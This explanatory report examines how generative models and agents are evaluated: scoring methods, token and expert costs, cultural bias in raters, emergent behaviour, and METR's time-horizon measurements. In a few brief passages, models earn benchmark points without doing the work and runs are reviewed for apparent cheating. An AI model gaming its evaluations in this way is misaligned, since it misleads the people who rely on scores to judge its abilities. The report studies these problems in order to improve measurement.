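# Cost, cultural bias and hard-to-foresee behaviour in the evaluation of generative models

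## What does evaluating a generative model involve?

A generative model is a trained system that produces text, images, code or actions in response to an input. Evaluating one means running it on a limited set of inputs, scoring the results, and judging from the scores how it will behave in use. Evaluators usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Developers run benchmarks before they release a model, and government institutes, academic researchers and companies choosing a product run them too.

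Generative models are harder to score than classifiers, an older kind of machine-learning system that sorts inputs into predefined categories. If a classifier labels a photograph of a mole "benign" and the biopsy comes back malignant, it was wrong, and a one-line program can count such errors. A generative model given the same photograph might write three paragraphs. Many different replies would be acceptable, and a reply can be right about the mole but still do harm by being too relaxed about when to see a doctor. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe a "Key Problem", which is that one idea can be worded in many ways and the best automatic tools for telling whether two wordings mean the same thing are themselves language models, the kind of system being evaluated.

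The same input can also produce different outputs, because most models pick each piece of text partly at random. Lowering a setting called temperature reduces this randomness, but some variation remains even at zero. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by government evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, attributes some of this remaining variation to how providers process requests in batches. A single answer is therefore only a sample of what the model might have written. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers deliberately leave the purpose of these systems open, so an evaluator has no complete list of uses to test.

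### The four parts, in one example

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) defines an evaluation, in its simplest form, as a set of inputs plus a metric. It helps to distinguish four parts: the inputs, the system tested, the scoring standard, and the inference from test results to how the system will behave in use.

People commonly describe symptoms to a chatbot to find out whether they should go to hospital. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults reported using AI chatbots for health information in the past year. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this request. It uses 914 cases from five public datasets, including chatbot conversations, forum posts and short invented case histories. Cases are rated on a four-level scale: stay at home and keep watch, see a doctor within weeks,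 see one within a day or two, or go to the emergency department now. For 247 cases, the researchers took the label from the original data. Five emergency physicians rated each of the others, and on 217 of these their agreement was barely above chance. The researchers set those 217 cases aside for separate analysis.

Linzmayer and colleagues tested twelve models, each together with instructions, settings and a required form of answer. They used two forms, one in which the model had to pick a level by letter and another in which it replied as it would to a user. They collected five answers per case in each form.

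A letter answer was scored as correct if it matched the physicians' label. For the free replies, another model inferred how urgent the advice was, using a rubric, which is a written set of criteria for each level. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate model by letter, matched the label on 85.3% of the clear cases by letter and 71.9% in conversation. Its advice was not urgent enough in 7.1% of cases by letter and 25.6% in conversation. In emergencies, replies commonly opened with something mild, such as contacting one's doctor, and listed the danger signs further down.

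When a model scores worse in conversation, the cause is probably partly worse advice and partly information lost when the scoring turns prose into one of four levels. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave GPT-5.2 one asthma case 25 times in each format. It was right 4 times when it had to answer with a letter and all 25 times when it could write freely, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Across 60 cases from an earlier study and six models, however, free text did slightly worse than the original letter format, at 78.7% against 81.8%. On the four clearest emergencies, the models fell short of the right urgency in 17% of letter answers and 50% of free-text answers. All of those free-text misses advised being seen the same day, which the scoring placed one level too low.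 The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the scorer reads it. The same doubt applies to the drop in AcuityBench.

The largest losses have turned up in the last part, the inference from test to use. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, wrote ten medical scenarios and first gave them in full to three models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Then 1,298 people in the UK worked through the scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. Those who could consult a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. A control group, most of whom used a search engine or their own knowledge, did better.

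*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) later split that fall into steps. Replacing the doctors' text with single messages written by patients lowered accuracy from 95% to 83%, and allowing a back-and-forth exchange lowered it to 64%. The paper attributes the remaining 30 points to what people did with the answers. These figures are rough, because the size of each step depends on the order of the steps. Still, the first two losses come from distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a test and those in actual use, and a better benchmark could reduce them. No set of test questions can capture the third, because it happens after the model has answered. The three models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues leave open whether stronger ones would narrow or widen the gap. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*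 (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a similar disconnect between scores and usefulness across 28 deployments, including some outside medicine, in schools, law and software.

### Three ways of scoring

Evaluators can get around the Key Problem in three ways. They can narrow the task until a program can check the model's output against a known answer, have people judge the output, or have another model judge it.

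One way to evaluate a model is to check its output against a known answer, which works for multiple-choice questions, exact numbers and computer code that either passes its tests or fails them. This is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it gives wrong results when the check is stricter than the task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a benchmark on which its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42%. The checking program had rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The model scored 95% after these problems were fixed and the software around it was made less restrictive.

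A rater is a person who judges a model's outputs for an evaluation. Raters can judge open-ended answers, but this takes time and money, and raters can disagree. When two AcuityBench researchers labelled the same 132 replies with the same rubric, they agreed exactly on 73.3% of them.

An automated judge is a model that scores the outputs of other models. The one in AcuityBench agreed with the two human labellers on 74.8% to 83.8% of those replies, at least as often as the labellers agreed with each other. But a judge and a human can give the same verdict for different reasons. In an example from *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a clinician and a judge model both marked a medical answer as incomplete. The clinician's reason was that it lacked a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's was that it didn't mention conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous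 complication of pregnancy. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automated judges against human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that automation draws evaluators towards what a machine can score easily, which may not be what they set out to measure.

A score from any evaluation method needs a point of comparison. A human baseline is the measured performance or working time of people on the same tasks, and without one it is hard to know whether a score of 10% is poor or remarkable. Benchmarks also become saturated when the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them or puts an upper bound on what they might be able to do.

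### Agents, runs and tokens

Much current evaluation concerns agents. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The scaffold is the software around the model that makes it an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. An agent's score always reflects both the model and the scaffold. A run is one complete attempt by a model or agent at one task. Models read and write in tokens, small units of text that are often only part of a word, and providers charge per token. A reply about a rash may take a few hundred tokens, while an agent that searches files, reads error messages and tries again can use vastly more.

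Scoring an agent requires checking the outcome rather than relying on the agent's report. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the evaluator checks whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Even this check can mislead. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the test's designers had anticipated.

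A model's results can vary between runs of the same task, so evaluators repeat the runs. The meaning of the score depends on how they combine the results. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of independent runs at a task. The chance of at least one success in three runs is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. The first figure is relevant to a programmer who can test three proposed repairs and keep the one that works, and the second to an airline whose customers each get one try. For longer work, evaluators also report a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

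### What the scores decide, and where the difficulties come from

An evaluation before release informs decisions about whether to release a model, with which safeguards and for which uses. Rauh and colleagues list three functions of safety evaluation: to give assurance about effects on the public, to show developers what to change, and to inform governance. Weidinger and colleagues observe that benchmark scores also appear in marketing, procurement guidelines and public policy. These decisions all concern the model in use, with people and inputs that were not in the test. This difference between test and use causes problems, and each of the four parts contributes to them.

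Inputs and runs cost money. AcuityBench is a modest benchmark of short texts, yet it took more than 3,300 ratings by physicians. Running twelve models on 914 cases, five times in each of two formats, produces about 110,000 answers, half of which a judge model then had to process. More precise scores also cost more, because halving a score's statistical error takes roughly four times as many independent observations. Agents raise all of these costs because their runs are longer and use more tokens.

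Scoring standards depend on who sets them. All the physicians who rated cases for AcuityBench were emergency specialists at one New York medical centre. The doctors who developed the scenarios for Bean and colleagues used a five-step scale, from self-care to an ambulance, that follows the British health system. Some local errors are clear under any standard. For example, one model in that study gave a user part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Whether other outputs count as errors depends on the rater. Rauh and colleagues mention image models that drew only Christian churches when asked for "a house of worship". A rater for whom the phrase means a church might see no problem, and raters from different cultures do apply different standards. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) recommends, following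 work in the social sciences, that evaluators settle what a concept means before deciding how to measure it, so that disagreements about values are not mistaken for disagreements about technique.

A test is smaller and shorter than the use it is meant to represent, and takes place before it, so some behaviour appears only after testing. People call this behaviour "emergent", a word with at least four senses that are easy to confuse.

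An emergent ability is nearly absent in smaller models but appears in larger ones, though nobody predicted it from the smaller models. This matters most to developers who use one model's results to plan the next.

Unforeseen behaviour can appear as a model is used more, even if the model itself has not changed. The elicitation probability is the chance that a model's answer to a given input shows a specified behaviour. If that chance is p, the behaviour appears at least once in n independent answers with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 100,000, an evaluator who samples five answers has about one chance in 20,000 of seeing the behaviour. If users send the same input a million times, at least one of them will almost certainly see it.

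Hard-to-foresee behaviour can emerge as a run gets longer. Small errors build on one another. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, finishes a hundred steps without error in only about 37% of runs. An agent's behaviour can also drift gradually away from its instructions during a long run, even if no single step looks like a mistake.

Finally, behaviour can emerge through interaction between a model and its users or among several agents. In the conversations that Bean and colleagues recorded, the models mentioned a relevant medical condition about two thirds of the time, but users named one only about a third of the time. Some effects take months to appear, such as a person's dependence on a chatbot for company. Yet Weidinger and colleagues, drawing on a review that ends in December 2023, report that under 6% of evaluations took account of human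 interaction with the system.

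## Why does running an evaluation cost so much?

Because most providers charge by the token, the bill for an evaluation has this form:

tasks × repetitions × tokens per run × price per token + grading + hardware

The cost of an evaluation depends partly on the number of tasks, the number of times each task is run and the length of each run. These factors multiply, so doubling all three makes this part of the cost eight times as large. Evaluators also pay for raters or automated judges to grade the results, and for hardware, which includes the computers on which an agent works and, in some tests, the chips on which it trains other models.

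### A worked bill

Providers charge less for input, the tokens a model reads, than for output, the tokens it writes. Input adds little to the cost of a test of short questions, but it can be most of the bill for an agent, because the scaffold usually sends the whole history of the run back to the model at every step. The total input therefore grows faster than the number of steps. Providers reduce this cost by caching text they have already processed and charging much less when the model reads it again.

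Suppose an evaluator gives 132 programming tasks to Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and runs each task three times. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, uses these task and repetition counts for the FrontierCode 2.0 test. The run lengths are invented for illustration. Each run has 50 steps and starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. Every step adds 2,000 tokens, half written by the model and half returned by its tools. Over each run, the model reads 3.45 million tokens, of which only 118,000 are new.

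Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to place text in its short-lived cache, a quarter more than the input price.

| Item in one run | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, placed in the cache | 118,000 | $10.00 | $1.18 |
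| Input read again from the cache | 3,332,000 | $0.20 | $0.67 |
| Output | 50,000 | $40.00 | $2.00 |
| Total | 3,500,000 | | $3.85 |

The 396 runs cost about $1,520 and would have cost about $11,700 without the cache. Doubling the steps per run from 50 to 100 would more than triple the tokens the model reads, to 11.9 million per run.

Actual costs are of similar magnitude. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* reports that testing the model on ten benchmarks cost $8,708. The model's 260 million output tokens cost $5,200 at $20 per million, so most of the other $3,500 was presumably for input.

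Grading adds to the cost when a program cannot check the answers. In GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, Artificial Analysis has each model attempt 100 tasks five times and applies 1,275 criteria to the answers. If every criterion gets its own verdict, grading one model takes 6,375 verdicts from a judge model. For a test of office work, the company uses judges from three developers to reduce favouritism towards any one family of models. Those judges are strong models running at medium to maximum effort, a setting that controls how long a model reasons, so they are not cheap either.

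### From short answers to agents

HELM, a set of 42 test scenarios that a Stanford group released in 2022, was already expensive for its time. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an overview published on the platform Hugging Face, reports that testing one commercial model on it cost between $85 and $10,926 in provider fees. Testing a model that researchers could run themselves took 540 to 4,200 hours on GPUs, the chips that train and run most models. The total for 30 models was roughly $100,000. Developers may face these costs many times because they also test unfinished versions of a model. The Pythia project released 2,464 intermediate versions of its 16 models so that others could study training, and testing all of them can cost more than training the models did.

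Reasoning models then raised the number of tokens per run, because they write out intermediate steps, often at great length, before they answer. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a 2025 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports what Artificial Analysis spent on a group of seven popular benchmarks. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, wrote more than 44 million tokens and cost $2,767 to test, while GPT-4o, which does not reason in this way, wrote about 5.5 million and cost $109. Testing o1 cost about 25 times as much because it wrote eight times as many tokens and the bill per token written was about three times as high. In 2026, Opus 5.5 wrote 260 million tokens, about six times o1's total, although on different and harder tests.

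Agents made evaluation more expensive by adding long histories, tools and a choice of scaffold. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, compared nine models on nine benchmarks covering web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service, and tried two scaffolds on some benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Their software spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the time needed from weeks to hours.

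That is less than $2 a run on average, but costs varied widely. One pass through the cheapest benchmark averaged $13, and one through the most expensive, a web-browsing test called Online Mind2Web, averaged over $450. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of that test because they expected running it to cost about $20,000, half of what they spent on everything else. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens at the time, 150 times the price of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

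The scaffold affects both the cost of an evaluation and the score. Kapoor and colleagues ran the same models with a general-purpose scaffold and with one built for the benchmark. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons, but it was less accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons on a software-repair test and 9 of 12 on a test of reproducing published research. On another benchmark, Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 cost $171 to run in one scaffold, while Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 in another and scored two percentage points lower. Because the models differed as well as the scaffolds, the ninefold gap in cost cannot be attributed to the scaffold alone.

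Some of the money went on runs whose results the team had to discard, because one scaffold for an airline customer-service test turned out to include actual test questions among its worked examples. Spending on extra reasoning often didn't help either, as a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

That last finding is now dated. The high setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, and each comparison used a single benchmark run, so chance could have decided many of the close ones. On the suite that Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much per task. But cost is still a poor guide to quality across different models. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 on the same suite at $1.27 per task, compared with $10.04 for Opus 5.5.

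### When the test includes training a model

Some evaluations test whether an agent can do machine-learning research, so the agent must train models during the test. MLE-bench, which OpenAI built from 75 past competitions on the data-science site Kaggle, gives the agent 24 hours on one GPU for each competition, so one attempt at all of them takes 1,800 GPU-hours. According to the overview on Hugging Face, this costs $2,700 in hardware, or about $5,500 with the fees for o1-preview, the model behind the agent. Testing six models three times each would cost close to $100,000.

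In PaperBench, also from OpenAI, an agent must replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the model fees at about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for the set. Grading is expensive too, because the judge has to check 8,316 criteria. It costs $66 per paper with o3-mini as the judge, and would cost about $830 with the stronger o1, twice as much as the attempt itself. A full evaluation with the cheaper judge costs about $9,500. OpenAI also offers a version that costs about $4,200, but it grades the agent's code without running it, so the evaluator doesn't learn whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

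The Well tests models that predict how physical systems, such as fluids and exploding stars, change over time. Researchers evaluate a new model design by training it on each of 16 datasets with five different learning rates, a setting that controls how strongly the model adjusts to each batch of data. Each training run takes 12 hours on an H100, a powerful GPU, and costs $30. One design needs 5 × 16 = 80 runs, which take 960 GPU-hours and cost about $2,400.

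Cheaper tokens do little to reduce these costs, because the rules of the test fix the hours of computing. Evaluators are also less able to save money by using smaller test sets, which works much better for short questions.

### Why one run is not enough

Most of the costs so far are for a single attempt at each task, or a few. The uncertainty in the resulting score can be large. If an agent succeeds on a proportion p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

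√(p(1 − p)/n)

An agent that solves 30 of 50 tasks scores 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors, or 14 points, in each direction. Reducing that margin to 3 points takes about 1,000 tasks.

Current agent benchmarks are far smaller than that. Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing, has 70 tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each one three times. GPT-6 Astra scores 63% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59%. Even if all 210 attempts were independent, each score would have a standard error of more than 3 points, so the four-point lead could be due to chance. Comparing the two models task by task would remove some of the noise, because both faced the same tasks.

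The 210 attempts are not in fact independent, since three attempts at one task share whatever makes it easy or hard. With n tasks and k runs of each, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

B/n + W/(nk)

where B is the variation in difficulty between tasks and W is the variation between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second term. Take the agent that scores 60% on 50 tasks and suppose that B and W are equal. Running every task eight times narrows the uncertainty from about 14 points to 10. Spending the same money on 400 tasks, each run once, narrows it to about 5. For an average score, then, new tasks are worth more than repetitions, provided that somebody can write them; paying experts to do so is a cost of its own.

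Evaluators need to run each task several times to measure how reliable an agent is. They use pass^k, the chance that all k runs at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The best-known example comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test in which agents handle customer-service requests. According to the Hugging Face overview, performance could fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when all eight runs had to succeed.

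If every task had the same 60% chance of success and the runs were independent, the result would have been 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. The measured figure is much higher because the chance of success varies from task to task. An agent that always solved a quarter of the tasks, and solved each of the others 47% of the time, would score about 60% on single runs and 25% on pass^8. Other patterns could also fit these numbers, but in this one the agent is dependable on some tasks and succeeds only about half the time on the rest, a difference that can't be seen in the average. A company could give the agent the tasks it handles dependably if it knew which ones they were.

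A high pass^k can also come from badly designed tasks. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks, and it would have passed the same ones on every run.

Running an evaluation eight times would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from about $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of testing one agent on PaperBench to more than $75,000. By April 2026 the leaderboard's team had paused testing new models to work on reliability. Some evaluators now build repetition into the score. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs a data-analysis test of 80 tasks five times and reports pass^5.

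### New abilities are expensive to test and soon cheap to use

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one point of Claude Fable 5 while costing $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. This was part of a two- to threefold drop in the price of near-leading performance over eight days.

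Evaluators benefit less than users do, because they have to keep testing the newest models and have to use harder tasks once the old benchmarks are saturated. In September 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis reported an average cost per task of $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 for Claude Fable 5.1. By late October, the figures were $6.24 and $13.04. The company had replaced several of its tests in between, which probably accounts for most of the rise.

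Cottier (2025) argued in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough and timely testing of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year, yet many people can afford to use an ability soon after it first appears. At Roodman's rate, a task that costs $10 today will cost less than $1 in a year. Evaluators who wait for the price to fall get their results when users already have the ability, but testing at once with a small token budget may miss it.

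A small token budget understates what a model can do more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute gave six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow on five benchmarks, and let them submit answers repeatedly. They ran each task five times telling the models whether each answer was right, and five times without telling them. When a run grew too long for a model to read at once, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The table gives the average gain over the upper end of the usual budget.

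| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

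The two large gains varied widely between models, and the one on FrontierMath was measured on only 12 problems. The small gains have different explanations. On HealthBench, using over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. On TerminalBench, the researchers raised the limit by less than half, and all six models were still improving when they reached it, so a higher limit might have led to larger gains. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets than older ones. Evaluators who keep an old, small limit so that results stay comparable can therefore underestimate progress between generations.

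An evaluation's budget covers the number of answers a model can submit as well as the tokens it uses. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct. When they scored only the first or last answer, which may be closer to ordinary use, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. Such generous rules suit an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could find a security flaw if it kept trying and had a way to check its attempts.

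A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how much computing the model used. Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort scores 35 on the October suite, one point below Claude Haiku 5.5, a weaker model, at maximum effort. A table that omitted the effort settings could make Haiku look like the stronger model. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a curve of performance against computing used, state their rules on attempts and feedback, and compare generations of models at matching computing budgets. Since June 2026, Artificial Analysis has reported the average cost, time and output tokens per task alongside its scores.

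Evaluations need to report cost in both dollars and tokens, because the two can rank models differently. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 was among the best choices for its token use on three of eight benchmarks, but was among the best for its dollar cost on only one. Prices also change after publication, so a cost in dollars needs a date. By the time Kapoor and colleagues wrote, the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release.

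## What do experts, human comparisons and access add to the cost?

As models improve, evaluators need harder tasks, which fewer people can write, check or attempt. A task that would take a security engineer a week needs one such engineer to design it and another to confirm that the instructions are clear and the scoring works. Ideally, several more then attempt it to provide a human baseline for the model's result. These people are expensive and usually have other work.

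Much of the labour goes into repairing existing tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced models, describes enlarging a set of tasks from 170 to 228. It dropped 15 of the old tasks and revised 53 others, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring contained errors, or a model could earn the points without doing the work.

### How people's working time becomes a score

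METR uses these tasks to estimate time horizons, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a skilled person seconds, and the longest take around 30 hours.

To time the longer tasks, the researchers hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, who worked in the same computer environment as the agents. The researchers recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. The study used more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours, including attempts by METR staff at the short tasks. On HCAST, the largest group of tasks, only 286 of roughly 460 attempts counted as successes.

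A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, whereas an ordinary average would be 5 hours. If nobody succeeds, the researchers estimate the length.

Agents then attempt each task about eight times, and the researchers fit a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

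Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h and β are the values that best fit the curve. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, h was 59 minutes, and the model reached 80% success on tasks of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. On the same curve, its chance of success is 33% on a two-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour one.

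METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Because the result is in hours, people often mistake it for the time an agent can work unattended. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could divide them up. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

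The hours also reflect how long a newcomer takes. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Work that takes a contractor eight hours could therefore take a maintainer between about half an hour and an hour and a half.

### The price of longer tasks

METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. Early in 2026 Lawrence Chan, one of the authors of the time-horizon paper, estimated what it would cost to add 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Two human baselines per task come to

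50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours

which is more than the original study spent on all 170 tasks. Chan put the cost upwards of a million dollars, or at least $310 an hour, before anyone has paid for writing the tasks.

Failed attempts would add to this. If people succeeded as often as they did on HCAST, 100 successes would take about 160 attempts, or some 5,100 hours if failures lasted as long as successes. Each attempt would also take most of a working week, so a small pool of specialists would need months, during which models would keep improving.

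METR has mostly gone without such baselines. Of the 31 tasks in its enlarged set that take eight hours or more, it had measured human times for five and estimates for the other 26. METR later compared estimates with measured times for tasks that had both, and concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore take two hours or 32.

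Every new evaluation also takes staff time. METR runs each task six times, for about a thousand runs in all. Its computers could in theory finish these in a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because tasks and software break and several people review the runs that look like cheating.

### Saturation removes the upper bound

Developers often justify a release partly by showing that the model cannot do something dangerous. To show this, they need an upper bound on the model's abilities, and a benchmark gives one only if it contains enough tasks that the model fails.

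Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded at more than 80% of METR's tasks. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by drawing thousands of random samples from its tasks and runs and fitting a curve to each. Some samples contain hardly any long tasks that the model failed, so the curve falls to 50% only far beyond the data. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, so the upper bound of 66 hours is an extrapolation to more than twice the length of the longest task.

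Anthropic had the same difficulty when Opus 4.6 reached the top of the company's own tests that had ruled out a higher level of dangerous capability in earlier models. It instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. A survey like this costs far less than 3,200 hours of human baselines, but outsiders have reason to discount the opinions of a developer's own employees.

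In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update has a harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best public model will pass 32 hours within about a month. It would then complete Chan's 50 tasks about half the time. The tasks would still help to rank models, but they would do little to set an upper limit on estimates of what the best one might do.

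The human comparison has also become somewhat less useful. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested, and beating the available experts doesn't show whether a model is slightly better than them or far better. METR's update therefore also includes work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. Models have plenty of room to improve on such tasks, but no program can check the answers, so experts who are no longer needed as a baseline have to grade them instead.

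### How far the numbers can be trusted

A strong model's exact horizon depends heavily on choices that the analyst could reasonably have made differently. METR tested many of these choices in March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its fitting method that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter. Opus 4.6 had failed a few tasks shorter than 15 minutes. When the analyst changed those failures to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, despite the better record.

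The cause is the shape of the curve, which starts from near-certain success on very short tasks. A few careless failures on those tasks make the whole curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other plausible curves lowered the horizon by up to 35%. Leaving out METR's published tasks lowered it by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, largely because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few published research tasks.

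Measurements of how long tasks take humans are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Such errors tend to inflate the results of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are often ones whose times were overestimated. A rough correction reduced the time horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though the analyst was very unsure of the correction's size.

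ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that taking failed human attempts into account has the opposite effect, raising horizons by 28% to 47%. One of the original paper's main authors had explained for METR that the team left these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

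Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also question whether equal multiples of human time represent equal progress. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for AI, then compared these estimates with the human times. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising with human time beyond 30 hours as it has so far.

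The estimated growth rate has held up much better than the individual horizons. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the error would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated a general ability score for each model, and after rescaling, these scores almost exactly reproduce METR's chart.

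An error that grew with task length could still distort the trend. Such an error might arise if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

All of this concerns fairly tidy technical work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or the need to coordinate in real time. The tasks scored 3.2 on average, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Horizons also differ between subjects, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

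### Measuring how much AI helps people

An uplift study directly measures how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, or with different models, and compare what the groups achieve. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill from those who don't, or may use it for easier work. A time horizon doesn't show how much faster somebody works with a model, because that depends on how long the person spends writing instructions, waiting for output and checking it.

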